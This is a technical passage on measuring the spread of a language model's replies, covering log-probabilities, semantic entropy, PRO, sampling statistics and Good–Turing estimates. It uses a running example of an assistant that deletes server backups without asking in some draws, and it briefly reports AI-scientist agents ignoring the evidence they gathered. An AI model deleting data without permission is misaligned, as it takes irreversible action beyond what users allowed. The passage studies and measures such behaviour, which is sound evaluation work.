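The same text can come from more than one sequence of tokens. In the table, the fourth token is "backups", but the model also gave "back" a probability of 0.02. If "ups" follows "back" with a probability of 0.9, these two tokens produce the same word with a probability of 0.018. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that produce it. Including this second sequence raises the total from 0.237 to 0.241 if the later probabilities stay the same.

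That difference is small, but saving only the text can cause a larger one. When the researcher later converts the text back into tokens, the software may split a word differently than the model did. It then scores a sequence that the model never drew, and perhaps one to which the model assigned a very low probability. Storing the token IDs along with the text avoids this. Different models also split text differently, so their mean log-probabilities per token are not comparable. Dividing the summed log-probability by the number of characters is fairer, though it doesn't remove the other distortions of averaging.

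The same tokens may get slightly different log-probabilities when the software scores them again. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first and then adding their sum to 256 gives 258. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions.

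These differences can build up over a long reply. If every token's log-probability shifted by 0.01 in the same direction, the sum for 300 tokens would shift by 3, and the reply's probability would change by a factor of about 20. Independent errors mostly cancel, so with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token, the sum would have a standard deviation of only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.2. Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee identical results. OpenAI promised only its best effort to make seeded requests repeatable, and has since deprecated the option. Scoring one saved reply several times shows how large the differences are on a particular system.

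### Hidden reasoning

Log-probabilities recorded after hidden reasoning hold only for that reasoning, which is why Gu and colleagues switched it off. Writing *z* for the reasoning, the true probability of a reply is

$$P(y \mid h) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid h)\,p(y \mid h, z)$$

The sum covers every piece of reasoning the model could have produced, but the record of one reply contains *p*(*y* | *h*, *z*) only for the piece the model did produce.

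Suppose the model in the server example concludes in a quarter of its draws that the backups are safe to remove, and a particular delete command then has a probability of 0.98. In the other three quarters it decides to ask, and the command has a probability of 0.01. The overall probability of the command is 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.01, or about 0.25, but any single record would show either 0.98 or 0.01.

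With access to the reasoning, a researcher can draw *M* pieces of it and average the results:

$$\hat{P}(y \mid h) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid h, z_i)$$

The average has to be taken over the probabilities. Averaging the log-probabilities in this example and converting back would give about 0.03, because the many values of 0.01 lower the result.

The method works better for a short command than for a long reply. A long reply usually repeats details from the reasoning before it, so its exact wording has almost no chance of appearing after any other reasoning. The average then depends almost entirely on one term, which makes the estimate unreliable. Adding the log-probabilities of the reasoning tokens to those of the reply doesn't help, because the sum gives the probability of that reasoning and that reply together, which is far smaller than the overall probability of the reply.

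### Which services return log-probabilities in late 2026

OpenAI's strongest GPT-6 models don't return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability, temperature and top-p settings unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that option, so within this family only GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return the values. But GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default. Switching its reasoning off may change its replies, and the researcher would be measuring a different set-up from the one most users have.

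The log-probabilities may also omit tool calls, even when those contain the most important tokens. OpenAI describes the values as covering the text of the message, and tool calls arrive in a separate field. If the assistant in the server example issued its delete command as a tool call, the record might contain no log-probabilities for that command.

Users have reported further gaps. The forum post *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* describes tests in which GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability with reasoning off, but requests for two or more top tokens caused server errors. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 top tokens, while its smaller version still failed. In another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got empty lists after switching on structured outputs, a feature that forces replies into a fixed format. These are individual reports, and OpenAI may have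 fixed the faults since.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that the feature had suddenly stopped working for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. One of them then lost it on Gemini 2.5 too. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the loss was a bug and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer Interactions API lacks the settings for requesting log-probabilities, so they can be unavailable there even when the model supports them.

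Researchers have more control over models whose weights they can download. Text Generation Inference (TGI), a Hugging Face program for running such models, returns the chosen token's log-probability and, on request, those of the most likely alternatives. As *Add scores output from TGI* explains, these values are enough to score a whole reply but not to reconstruct the model's logits. Anyone running the model directly can also feed a saved reply back through it. One pass gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, so short lists of alternatives and unclear sampling settings are no longer a problem.

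Biderman and colleagues point out that missing log-probabilities also make it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. Many standard benchmarks need these values. Without them, outsiders have to trust the developer's own figures or judge generated text instead, which adds variation from the prompt format and from how the software extracts the answer.

### Log-probabilities from AI scientists

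In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested three models as agents, which use tools over many steps, on scientific problems in eight fields. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, they recorded a log-probability at each step of every assistant message and averaged the values within each field.

The mean token log-probability was −0.20 for tasks with a known procedure, such as training a model to predict the properties of materials. It was about −0.27 for three harder kinds of task: working out a molecule's structure from spectra, identifying ions in a solution and planning a chemical synthesis. These means correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.82 and 0.76.

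Ríos-García and colleagues compared the token log-probabilities with results from another experiment, in which agents received part of an earlier successful run and continued from there. In the fields with known procedures, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate above its usual level. In the three harder fields, agents improved only when they received a nearly complete run. The researchers connect this to the model's lower confidence in its tokens.

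On average, the model's tokens were less predictable in the harder fields. But the comparison covers only a few fields and uses log-probabilities from one model, and the difficulty of the tasks could explain both results. The type of text could also matter, since chemical notation may be harder to predict than ordinary prose even when the chemistry is right.

High token probabilities didn't mean careful reasoning either, since an agent can write fluent, predictable sentences while ignoring a result. Across the three models, agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 82% of the analysed runs on tasks with known procedures, compared with 60% on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses.

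The means also depend on how the team calculated them. It saved the log-probability of the most likely token at each step, which is the chosen token at a temperature of 0. At 0.7, the temperature used for the experiment with partial runs, the software sometimes draws a different token, and the saved values then overstate the message's probability. The description excludes control tokens with a value of exactly 0, but the formula for the mean excludes every token with a value of 0. If half of all tokens had a value of 0 and the calculation dropped them, a true mean of −0.10 would appear as −0.20.

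Pooling all the tokens in a field gives long messages more weight in the mean. The mean also can't show which step made a run go wrong, or how likely the agent was to choose another experiment at that point. The team has published the token-level values, which would be a better starting point for those questions.

Ríos-García and colleagues measured reliability with repeated runs instead. For molecular structures and ions, the probability that every run in a set would succeed fell below 0.05 once the set had four to six runs. The mean log-probabilities would not have been enough to calculate this.

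### Working from samples alone

Repeated draws avoid most of the problems with log-probabilities. Each draw from a reasoning model includes fresh reasoning, so the share of replies that delete the backups averages over *z*, even if the provider hides the reasoning. The draws also reflect the temperature and truncation the service used, and it doesn't matter how the model split the words into tokens. OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 replies to one request, which count as separate draws because the model generates each one independently.

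Samples can't show how close the model came to doing something else. If all 20 replies ask for permission, the chance of an immediate deletion could be one in 50 or one in a million, and a log-probability at the right position might tell these apart. A researcher who has only the text also can't work out how likely a particular long reply was.

One-word answers often repeat across samples, and each answer's share of the samples directly estimates its probability. Long replies almost never repeat word for word, so before estimating probabilities this way, the researcher has to decide which texts count as the same reply.

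## Sorting replies by meaning and measuring their spread

Two replies can have no words in common and still amount to the same decision. In the server example, "May I delete the old backups?" and "Those archives look removable; shall we clear them?" both ask for permission. A single added word can also reverse the outcome, as when "not" is added to "I will delete the backups now." Sorting by exact wording would probably put the 20 replies into 20 groups of one, even if the assistant had asked for permission every time.

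*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem with a model that, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). No wording has more than half the probability, but the two that mean Paris have a combined probability of 0.9.

### Grouping the replies

Kuhn and colleagues group replies that entail each other. One sentence entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The software compares each reply in turn with one member of every existing group. The reply joins a group if the entailment holds in both directions, and starts a new group if none matches. With 20 replies of three types, this takes at most 54 comparisons, against 190 for all possible pairs. The software also attaches the question to each reply, because a reply such as "Paris" is not a claim on its own.

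A small language model, DeBERTa-large, classifies whether one reply entails another. It was 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage of text, measured against 300 answers that Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand.

This method's typical error is to separate replies that differ only in detail. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gives the example of a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers said 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software counted two meanings. In the server example, a strict test could split up the 13 requests for permission just because some list the size of each backup.

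It can also merge answers that it should keep apart. In an example from OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group behind the *Nature* study, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. Groups can also grow through chains of such errors. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) adds a claim to a group if it matches any one member, so A can end up with C because both match B. The paper breaks up the larger groups with a second clustering algorithm.

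A researcher can instead define the categories in advance and have a language model, the grader, assign each reply to one. In the server example, the categories would be "ask first", "delete at once", "decline" and "other". The grader can then ignore differences in detail, and the share of replies in each category can be compared across prefixes and models. The graders in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation counted known kinds of misbehaviour in much the same way. Fixed categories work poorly when a reply fits none of them well. For example, an assistant might delete the oldest backup and ask about the others, and without a rule for this case the grader could count the reply as "ask first". An "other" category helps if someone reads the replies assigned to it.

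If nobody knows the categories yet, the grader can form the groups itself. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt to have a model group all the answers to a question at once and ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" counts as a plain "Paris". Ignoring hedging suits a study of factual answers, but not a study of how often an assistant admits doubt. *Calibrated?* (2026), a paper on medical questions, has GPT-5-mini group answers that express the same clinical idea. The paper notes that several groupings may be equally valid, and it reports a manual check of only 50 groups.

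The method that needs the least computation uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The software groups replies whose similarity exceeds a threshold. *HEDGE* (2025) points out that this method processes each reply only once, whereas checking entailment requires a model to read pairs of replies, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of replies. But embeddings mostly capture a text's topic, so "I will delete the backups" and "I will not delete the backups" may well end up in the same group.

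The threshold also needs justifying. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a cosine similarity threshold of 0.75, based on an evaluation by native speakers. *HEDGE* picks the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. That choice is reasonable for an error detector, but the resulting groups may differ from those a person would make.

For the server example, fixed categories are the best choice, because the researcher already knows which actions matter.

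### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy summarises the shares of the reply types in a single number. If *P*(*c* | *h*) is the probability that a reply to prefix *h* belongs to type *c*, then

$$SE(h) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid h)\,\ln P(c \mid h)$$

For the 13, 5 and 2 draws in the server example, this gives

$$-(0.65 \ln 0.65 + 0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.10 \ln 0.10) \approx 0.28 + 0.35 + 0.23 = 0.86$$

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. The result would be 0 if all the replies were of one type, and it would be ln 3, or 1.10, if the three types were equally common. Raising *e* to the power 0.86 gives about 2.4, so the replies are as spread out as 2.4 equally common types would be. Counting each of 20 different wordings as its own type gives ln 20, or 3.00, regardless of what the replies mean.

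In the Paris example, grouping lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33 nats. Kuhn and colleagues report 0.31 and 0.16, which match 0.94 divided by the number of answers and 0.33 divided by the number of groups.

The entropy depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the replies. Merging "ask first" and "decline" into one type, "did not delete", would lower it to 0.56. If seven of the 13 requests concerned all the backups and six only the oldest, counting them separately would raise it to 1.31. The assistant's behaviour is the same in each case. Entropies from two studies are comparable only if both used the same grouping rule.

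Semantic entropy also doesn't depend on which type of reply has which share. An assistant that deleted the backups in 13 draws, asked in five and declined in two would have the same score of 0.86. A report on safety needs the table of shares, and the entropy can at most supplement it.

### Counting draws or adding probabilities

The researcher can estimate each type's share by counting draws, as above, an approach that Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy. If log-probabilities are available, the researcher can instead add up the probabilities of the sampled replies within each type and divide by the total for all types. The two estimates can differ greatly when there are few draws.

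Suppose the five deletions in the server example are short commands with a probability of 0.01 each, and the other 15 replies are longer, with a probability of one in a million each.

| Reply type | Draws | Share by counting | Share by adding probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 13 | 65% | 0.03% |
| Delete at once | 5 | 25% | 99.97% |
| Decline | 2 | 10% | 0.004% |

Adding up the probabilities of the sampled wordings in each type makes deletion look almost certain and lowers the entropy from 0.86 to about 0.003. The error comes from the wordings that the sample missed. If the true probabilities are 0.25 for deletion and 0.65 for asking, the five sampled commands cover a fifth of deletion's probability, while the 13 sampled requests cover only about 1/50,000 of asking's. Counting the draws of each type avoids this problem, however many wordings a type has.

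For short answers, adding probabilities can be better than counting draws. If three draws in the Paris example return each of the three wordings once, counting gives Paris 67%, while adding gives exactly 90% because the sample covers every possible answer. Each distinct wording should be added only once, since its probability already reflects how often it comes up.

Farquhar and colleagues instead add up length-normalised probabilities (typical token probabilities), although they concede that this has little theoretical justification. In practice, this gives results close to those from counting. With typical token probabilities of 0.80 for the requests, 0.85 for the deletions and 0.75 for the refusals, the shares are 64%, 26% and 9%. This may be one reason the two versions performed about equally well in the *Nature* study.

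### Predicting wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues developed semantic entropy to predict when a model's answer is wrong. They reasoned that a model without a firm answer will give different ones when sampled repeatedly. They tested it on models from the OPT family with up to 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 conversational questions from CoQA, which are about a passage the model can read. They drew ten answers per question.

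The usual score in this research is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Semantic entropy reached 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than entropy over exact wordings. Counting the different meanings among the ten answers gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the answers had an average of 1.89 different meanings for questions the model got right and 3.89 for questions it got wrong.

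The *Nature* study repeated the test with newer models and full-sentence answers. Its main experiment covered six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five datasets of trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school maths. For each question, Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 1 and an eleventh at 0.1, which they checked for correctness. They used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. They withheld the source passages that come with some datasets, because models that could read them made too few mistakes.

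Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over wordings scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687.

The method targets answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The method misses errors that a model repeats consistently, because they produce low entropy.

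Farquhar and colleagues needed an extra step for longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people, but a resampled sentence often moved to another topic, such as family instead of profession. They therefore split each biography into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. On the resulting 150 claims, counting-based semantic entropy detected errors better than two methods that asked the model about its own claims. A researcher could use the same approach on an assistant's long replies, comparing one decision or claim at a time.

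The *Nature* study also changed the formula. The formula printed in the 2023 paper averages −ln *P* over the types, giving each type equal weight. For shares of 65%, 25% and 10%, it gives 1.37 nats, which is above the maximum possible entropy for three types, 1.10. The later version weights each type by its share, and OATML reports much better results with it. OATML also says that bugs made the earlier paper's results much worse than they should have been, and that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

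McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, ranked ten methods on four question-answering datasets, using five models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters. They found that counting draws underestimates entropy at the usual sample sizes. Two estimates of the total number of meanings, including those the sample missed, outranked all but one of the other methods that need only the text of the replies. So for flagging wrong answers, knowing how many different answers a model might give is often about as useful as knowing the exact probability of each.

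### PRO: using probabilities alone

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, argue that grouping by meaning is expensive, error-prone and unnecessary. Their method, PRO, takes the *K* likeliest replies, with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> down to *p*<sub>*K*</sub>, and computes

$$\text{PRO} = -\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

A threshold sets *K* by removing replies with low probabilities. The formula treats all the remaining probability as if it belonged to replies exactly as likely as the *K*th. The actual remaining replies are less likely, which would raise the entropy, so PRO can't exceed the entropy over exact wordings. This holds only if no reply missing from the sample is more likely than the *K*th.

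In the Paris example, a threshold of 0.4 keeps "Paris" and "It's Paris", and PRO is 0.80. If the second answer were "Rome" instead, PRO would still be 0.80, but semantic entropy would rise from 0.33 to 0.94 because the two answers would have different meanings.

PRO nevertheless did well when Nguyen and colleagues tested it with five models on three datasets of real short-answer questions. It had the best AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations, including two ties, and averaged 0.739, compared with 0.618 for semantic entropy. The probability of the most likely reply alone averaged 0.715, so it accounts for about four fifths of PRO's advantage over semantic entropy.

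The comparison put semantic entropy at a disadvantage because it is designed for replies drawn at random, and the ten replies to each question came from diverse beam search, which searches for likely and varied replies. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned PRO's threshold on about 100 questions for each combination of model and dataset, and the best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. For one model and dataset, they tried requiring more or less overlap, and PRO came first every time.

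These results make PRO a serious option for short factual answers when log-probabilities are available. It is much less suited to an assistant's replies. If only the likeliest reply passes the threshold, PRO equals minus that reply's log-probability, which for a long reply depends mostly on length. A researcher also can't use PRO to find out how often the assistant would delete the backups. Nguyen and colleagues list as a limitation that PRO ignores meaning.

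### How typical the sent reply was

Entropy describes the whole set of replies, but a researcher may also want to know whether the sent reply was typical of it. Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández (2023), in *Information Value*, propose measuring the distance between an utterance *y* and a set of alternatives *A*<sub>*h*</sub> sampled from the same context:

$$I(y \mid h) = d(y, A_h)$$

Researchers can measure the distance between a reply and its alternatives by comparing words, grammatical patterns (sequences of parts of speech) or meaning, using embeddings for meaning. They then take either the mean distance to all the alternatives or the distance to the nearest one.

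In the server example, suppose the distance is 0.1 between replies of the same type and 0.6 between replies of different types. The sent reply asked for permission, so 12 alternatives are at a distance of 0.1 and seven are at 0.6, which gives a mean of 0.28. If a refusal had been sent instead, the mean would be 0.57. The minimum distance would be 0.1 in both cases, because the set contains two refusals. The minimum shows only whether the model produced another reply like the one sent, so the mean is needed to show how common that kind of reply is.

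Giulianelli and colleagues tested the measure against human judgements of dialogue. In an earlier study, participants had read part of a conversation and rated how plausible a possible next turn was, from 1 to 5. Of the rated turns, 100 came from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls, and 100 from DailyDialog, a collection of written dialogues. Small language models such as GPT-2 generated the alternatives in sets of 10 to 100.

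Turns that were further in meaning from the alternatives got lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.70 for Switchboard and −0.58 for DailyDialog. The best measures based on token log-probabilities reached correlations of −0.51 and −0.46. Distance to the nearest alternative predicted ratings best, which makes sense because many different replies can be acceptable in a conversation.

These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever version of each measure did best on the same data. The task was also fairly easy, because nine of the ten candidates for each conversation were random turns from elsewhere in the collection, and most were probably off-topic. Telling a typical reply from an unusual but sensible one is harder. Token probabilities also did better on another test, which used sentences machine-translated into another language and back (−0.56 against −0.23).

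### Choosing a message and choosing its wording

A reply can be unusual in what it says or in how it says it. Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026), in *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, separate the two in a study of human speakers. They took sentences from Switchboard, cut each one after the main verb, and compared the speaker's actual ending with two sets of alternatives written by GPT-4o. Goal-directed alternatives express the same message in other words, while goal-agnostic alternatives are any plausible ways to finish the sentence. For example, if the speaker said "My boss confirmed that we were absolutely crazy", a goal-directed alternative ends with "that we were completely irrational" and a goal-agnostic one with "that the meeting has been rescheduled".

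They then used GPT-2 to measure surprisal, the negative log-probability of a continuation. Across 309 sentences, the speaker's own words had the lowest surprisal in the goal-directed set 53.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% by chance. In the goal-agnostic set, the figure was 15.2%, compared with 7.2% by chance. In an analysis of pairs of continuations, surprisal affected the choice among goal-directed alternatives about seven times as strongly as the choice among goal-agnostic ones.

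Log-probability therefore predicted how people worded a message much better than it predicted which message they chose. The size of the effect is uncertain because GPT-4o wrote the goal-directed alternatives by paraphrasing the speaker, and having to avoid the obvious wording could have made them less natural. The study also covers only one kind of choice point in English telephone calls.

For sampled replies, the goal-directed set corresponds to a single reply type and the goal-agnostic set to the whole sample. A researcher can make the same separation by comparing log-probabilities within a type to find unusual wordings, and using the types' shares of the sample to find unusual decisions.

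### Drawing the replies as a graph

Researchers can also look at the spread directly with GROVE, a tool introduced in *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, April 2026). It draws many replies as overlapping paths through one graph. GROVE turns each reply into a chain of words, then merges words from different replies if they match or have similar meanings in context. It doesn't merge words that occupy very different positions or whose merging would create a loop. Words that appear in more replies are larger. Each reply keeps its own continuous line so that readers don't follow the start of one reply into the end of another and read a sentence the model never produced.

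Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list in three online studies. Participants acted as game designers and examined short descriptions of fantasy monsters and places.

| Task | Participants | Better view | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more diverse | 47 | Graph | 12 percentage points |
| Answer detailed questions about one set of 20 | 44 | List | 5.7 points |
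| Find specific differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List | 10 points |

The accuracy figures exclude participants who ran out of time with one of the views, 11 in the diversity study and 18 in the study of single sets. In the diversity task, the two sets were sampled at temperatures 0.1 apart, and the set with the higher temperature always counted as correct. With so small a gap, that set may sometimes have been less varied by chance.

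Participants preferred the graph for judging diversity, and 80% liked the idea of combining it with a list. GROVE offers this combination, but the studies did not test it. The graph works best for short replies with a similar structure, such as several translations of the same line. When Reif and colleagues asked a model for stories about Seattle at a temperature of 1, the paths separated so early and often that the graph was unreadable.

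## How many alternatives to sample

Twenty draws were enough to show that the assistant in the server example usually asks before it deletes anything. If the true shares are 65%, 25% and 10%, the most common reply type is also the most frequent one in about 97% of samples of 20, and in 76% of samples of five. Other questions need more draws, because with only 20 a measured rate is imprecise, an entropy estimate tends to be too low, and a rare reply type may not appear.

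### The chance of missing a reply type

If a reply type has probability *p*, one draw misses it with probability 1 − *p*. The draws are independent, so the chance that all *K* of them miss it is

$$(1-p)^K$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing the type at least once, the researcher needs *K* to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| True share of the type | Chance that 20 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
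|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3% | 11 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

For small *p*, the last column is close to 3/*p*. A reply that the model gives one time in a million would take about three million draws.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the rate of a behavior that never appears in the sample. Suppose none of 20 draws deletes the backups. If the true rate were 14%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, because 0.86<sup>20</sup> is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 14%. An assistant that deletes the backups on one server in eight would still have about a 7% chance of passing a test of 20 draws.

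### The interval around a rate

The usual error bars on a share are the observed share, *p̂*, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*K*. This works poorly for small samples. It gives −3% to 23% for the two refusals in the server example, and 0% to 0% for a reply type that never appeared, which would mean complete certainty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show the same failures in a test of tool use with 20 questions. They also simulated 80,000 small evaluations whose true success rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

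$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2K} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{K} + \dfrac{z^2}{4K^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{K}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For five deletions in 20 draws, the interval runs from 11% to 47%. On a thousand servers in exactly this position, anywhere from 110 to 470 could lose their backups.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals for small samples. The bootstrap resamples the observed data many times to see how much the result varies, so if the 20 draws contain no deletion, none of the resamples will either. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

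Quadrupling the number of draws only roughly halves the width of the interval, which would run from 17% to 35% with 20 deletions in 80 draws. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked this on real model output in *Forking Fast*. They took 1,000 continuations per position for two multiple-choice questions, split them into separate subsets and compared the answers. The distance between subsets shrank with sample size to the power −0.49, close to the −0.5 expected from independent draws.

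Comparing two prefixes is harder than measuring one. For example, deletions might double from five in 20 to ten in 20 with an extra line of instructions. Two samples of 20 from the same distribution would differ by at least this much about 19% of the time, given the same total number of deletions (Fisher's exact test).

These intervals assume that the researcher fixed *K* in advance. A researcher who samples until the first deletion appears, then reports one deletion in that many draws, will overstate the rate on average. If the true rate is 25%, the reported rate would average 46%.

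They also assume that the reply types are correct. If a grader mistakes 4% of harmless replies for deletions, the measured rate will be about 4% even for a model that never deletes anything, and extra draws will make that figure look more precise without correcting it. Arawjo proposes having people label a small subset, estimating the grader's bias from it, and correcting the overall result.

### Why entropy comes out too low

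Entropy estimated from a few samples also tends to be too low. If there are two equally common reply types, the true entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Two sampled replies will be the same type half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and different types the other half, giving 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value.

Larger samples have the same bias to a smaller degree. Chance makes the observed shares more uneven than the true ones, and types that never appear contribute nothing. For *S* types and *K* draws, the average shortfall is roughly (*S* − 1)/(2*K*) nats once *K* is large enough for every type to appear. With three types, the shortfall is about 0.05 nats for 20 draws and 0.10 for ten.

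The shortfall grows when there are many rare types. McCabe and colleagues consider a case in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With only five meanings, the rarest would appear less than once on average in ten draws, the sample size in much of the research on semantic entropy.

### Good–Turing

The draws contain some information about the types they missed. If many types appeared exactly once, there are probably others that only just failed to appear. The Good–Turing estimator turns this into a number. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types that appeared once, the estimated probability that the next draw will be of a new type is

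$$\hat m_0 = \frac{f_1}{K}$$

According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea largely to Alan Turing, who developed it while working on the Enigma code. Turing had a simple argument for it, but Good later forgot the details.

*Forking* (2026) gives an identity that explains why it works. A type with probability *p* appears exactly once in *K* + 1 draws with probability (*K* + 1)*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Dividing by *K* + 1 leaves *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, which is the chance that the first *K* draws miss the type and the next draw produces it. Summing over all types gives the chance that the next draw is a new type.

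Suppose 20 replies at a later turn in the server conversation fall into five types, with counts of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Two types appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next reply will be a new type is 2/20, or 10%.

The number of types that appeared twice, *f*<sub>2</sub>, indicates how quickly this chance is falling. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates the fall per extra draw as 2*f*<sub>2</sub>/*K*², which is 0.005 here. Ten more draws would lower the chance of something new from 10% to roughly 5%. In the paper's simulations on two artificial distributions, both estimates were close to the true values on average over 100 trials.

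A single sample of 20 is much less reliable. In the original server example, the counts were 13, 5 and 2, so *f*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and Good–Turing puts the chance of a new type at zero, although an unseen type could still have a probability of up to 14%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution: with 95% confidence, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{K} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{K}}$$

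For 20 draws, the worst-case error bound is 1.18, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't be off by more than 1. For 1,000 draws, it is 0.16. Typical errors are smaller than the bound, but a Good–Turing estimate from 20 draws is still only rough.

The estimate also depends on how the researcher grouped the replies. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that when the software fails to merge paraphrases, *f*<sub>1</sub> rises and the estimated chance of a new type is too high. If 20 replies were all worded differently and each counted as a separate type, the estimate would be 100%.

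### Estimating the number of meanings

Good–Turing gives the probability of the missing types, but not how many there are. McCabe and colleagues call the total number of meanings a model could produce its semantic alphabet size. If the sample contains *k* types, the Good–Turing version of their estimate is

$$\hat S = \frac{kK}{K - f_1}$$

For the counts of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1, this gives 5 × 20/18, or 5.6 types. This is probably too low, because the formula uses the share of probability that the sample covered in place of the share of types, and unseen types are usually rarer than seen ones. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* uses another estimator, Chao1, which in its usual form adds *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>) to the observed number of types and gives seven for the same 20 replies.

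An older method, the Chao–Shen estimator, uses Good–Turing to correct the entropy. With *Ĉ* = 1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>/*K* for the estimated coverage, it is

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C\hat p_i \ln(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^K}$$

The formula first shrinks every observed share to leave some probability for the types missing from the sample. It then divides each type's contribution by its chance of appearing at least once in *K* draws, so the rare types in the sample also account for similarly rare types outside it. In the example, this raises the entropy from 1.16 to 1.37 nats.

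McCabe and colleagues changed the coverage estimate because Good–Turing fails when every reply is of a different type, which makes *K* − *f*<sub>1</sub> zero. They added a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the replies in each pair entail each other. This estimate can be a fraction because it doesn't require a yes-or-no decision on whether two replies match. Their hybrid uses the larger of the two estimates, or only the second if every reply is of a different type.

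They tested the hybrid with ten draws per question on their five models and four datasets. The true entropy is unknown, so they compared the results with semantic entropy from 100 draws. The hybrid had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The average mean squared error was 1.04 for plain counting, 0.70 for Chao–Shen and 0.51 for the hybrid. The gain was largest for questions with many possible answers. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the error for one Mistral model fell from 2.04 to 0.73.

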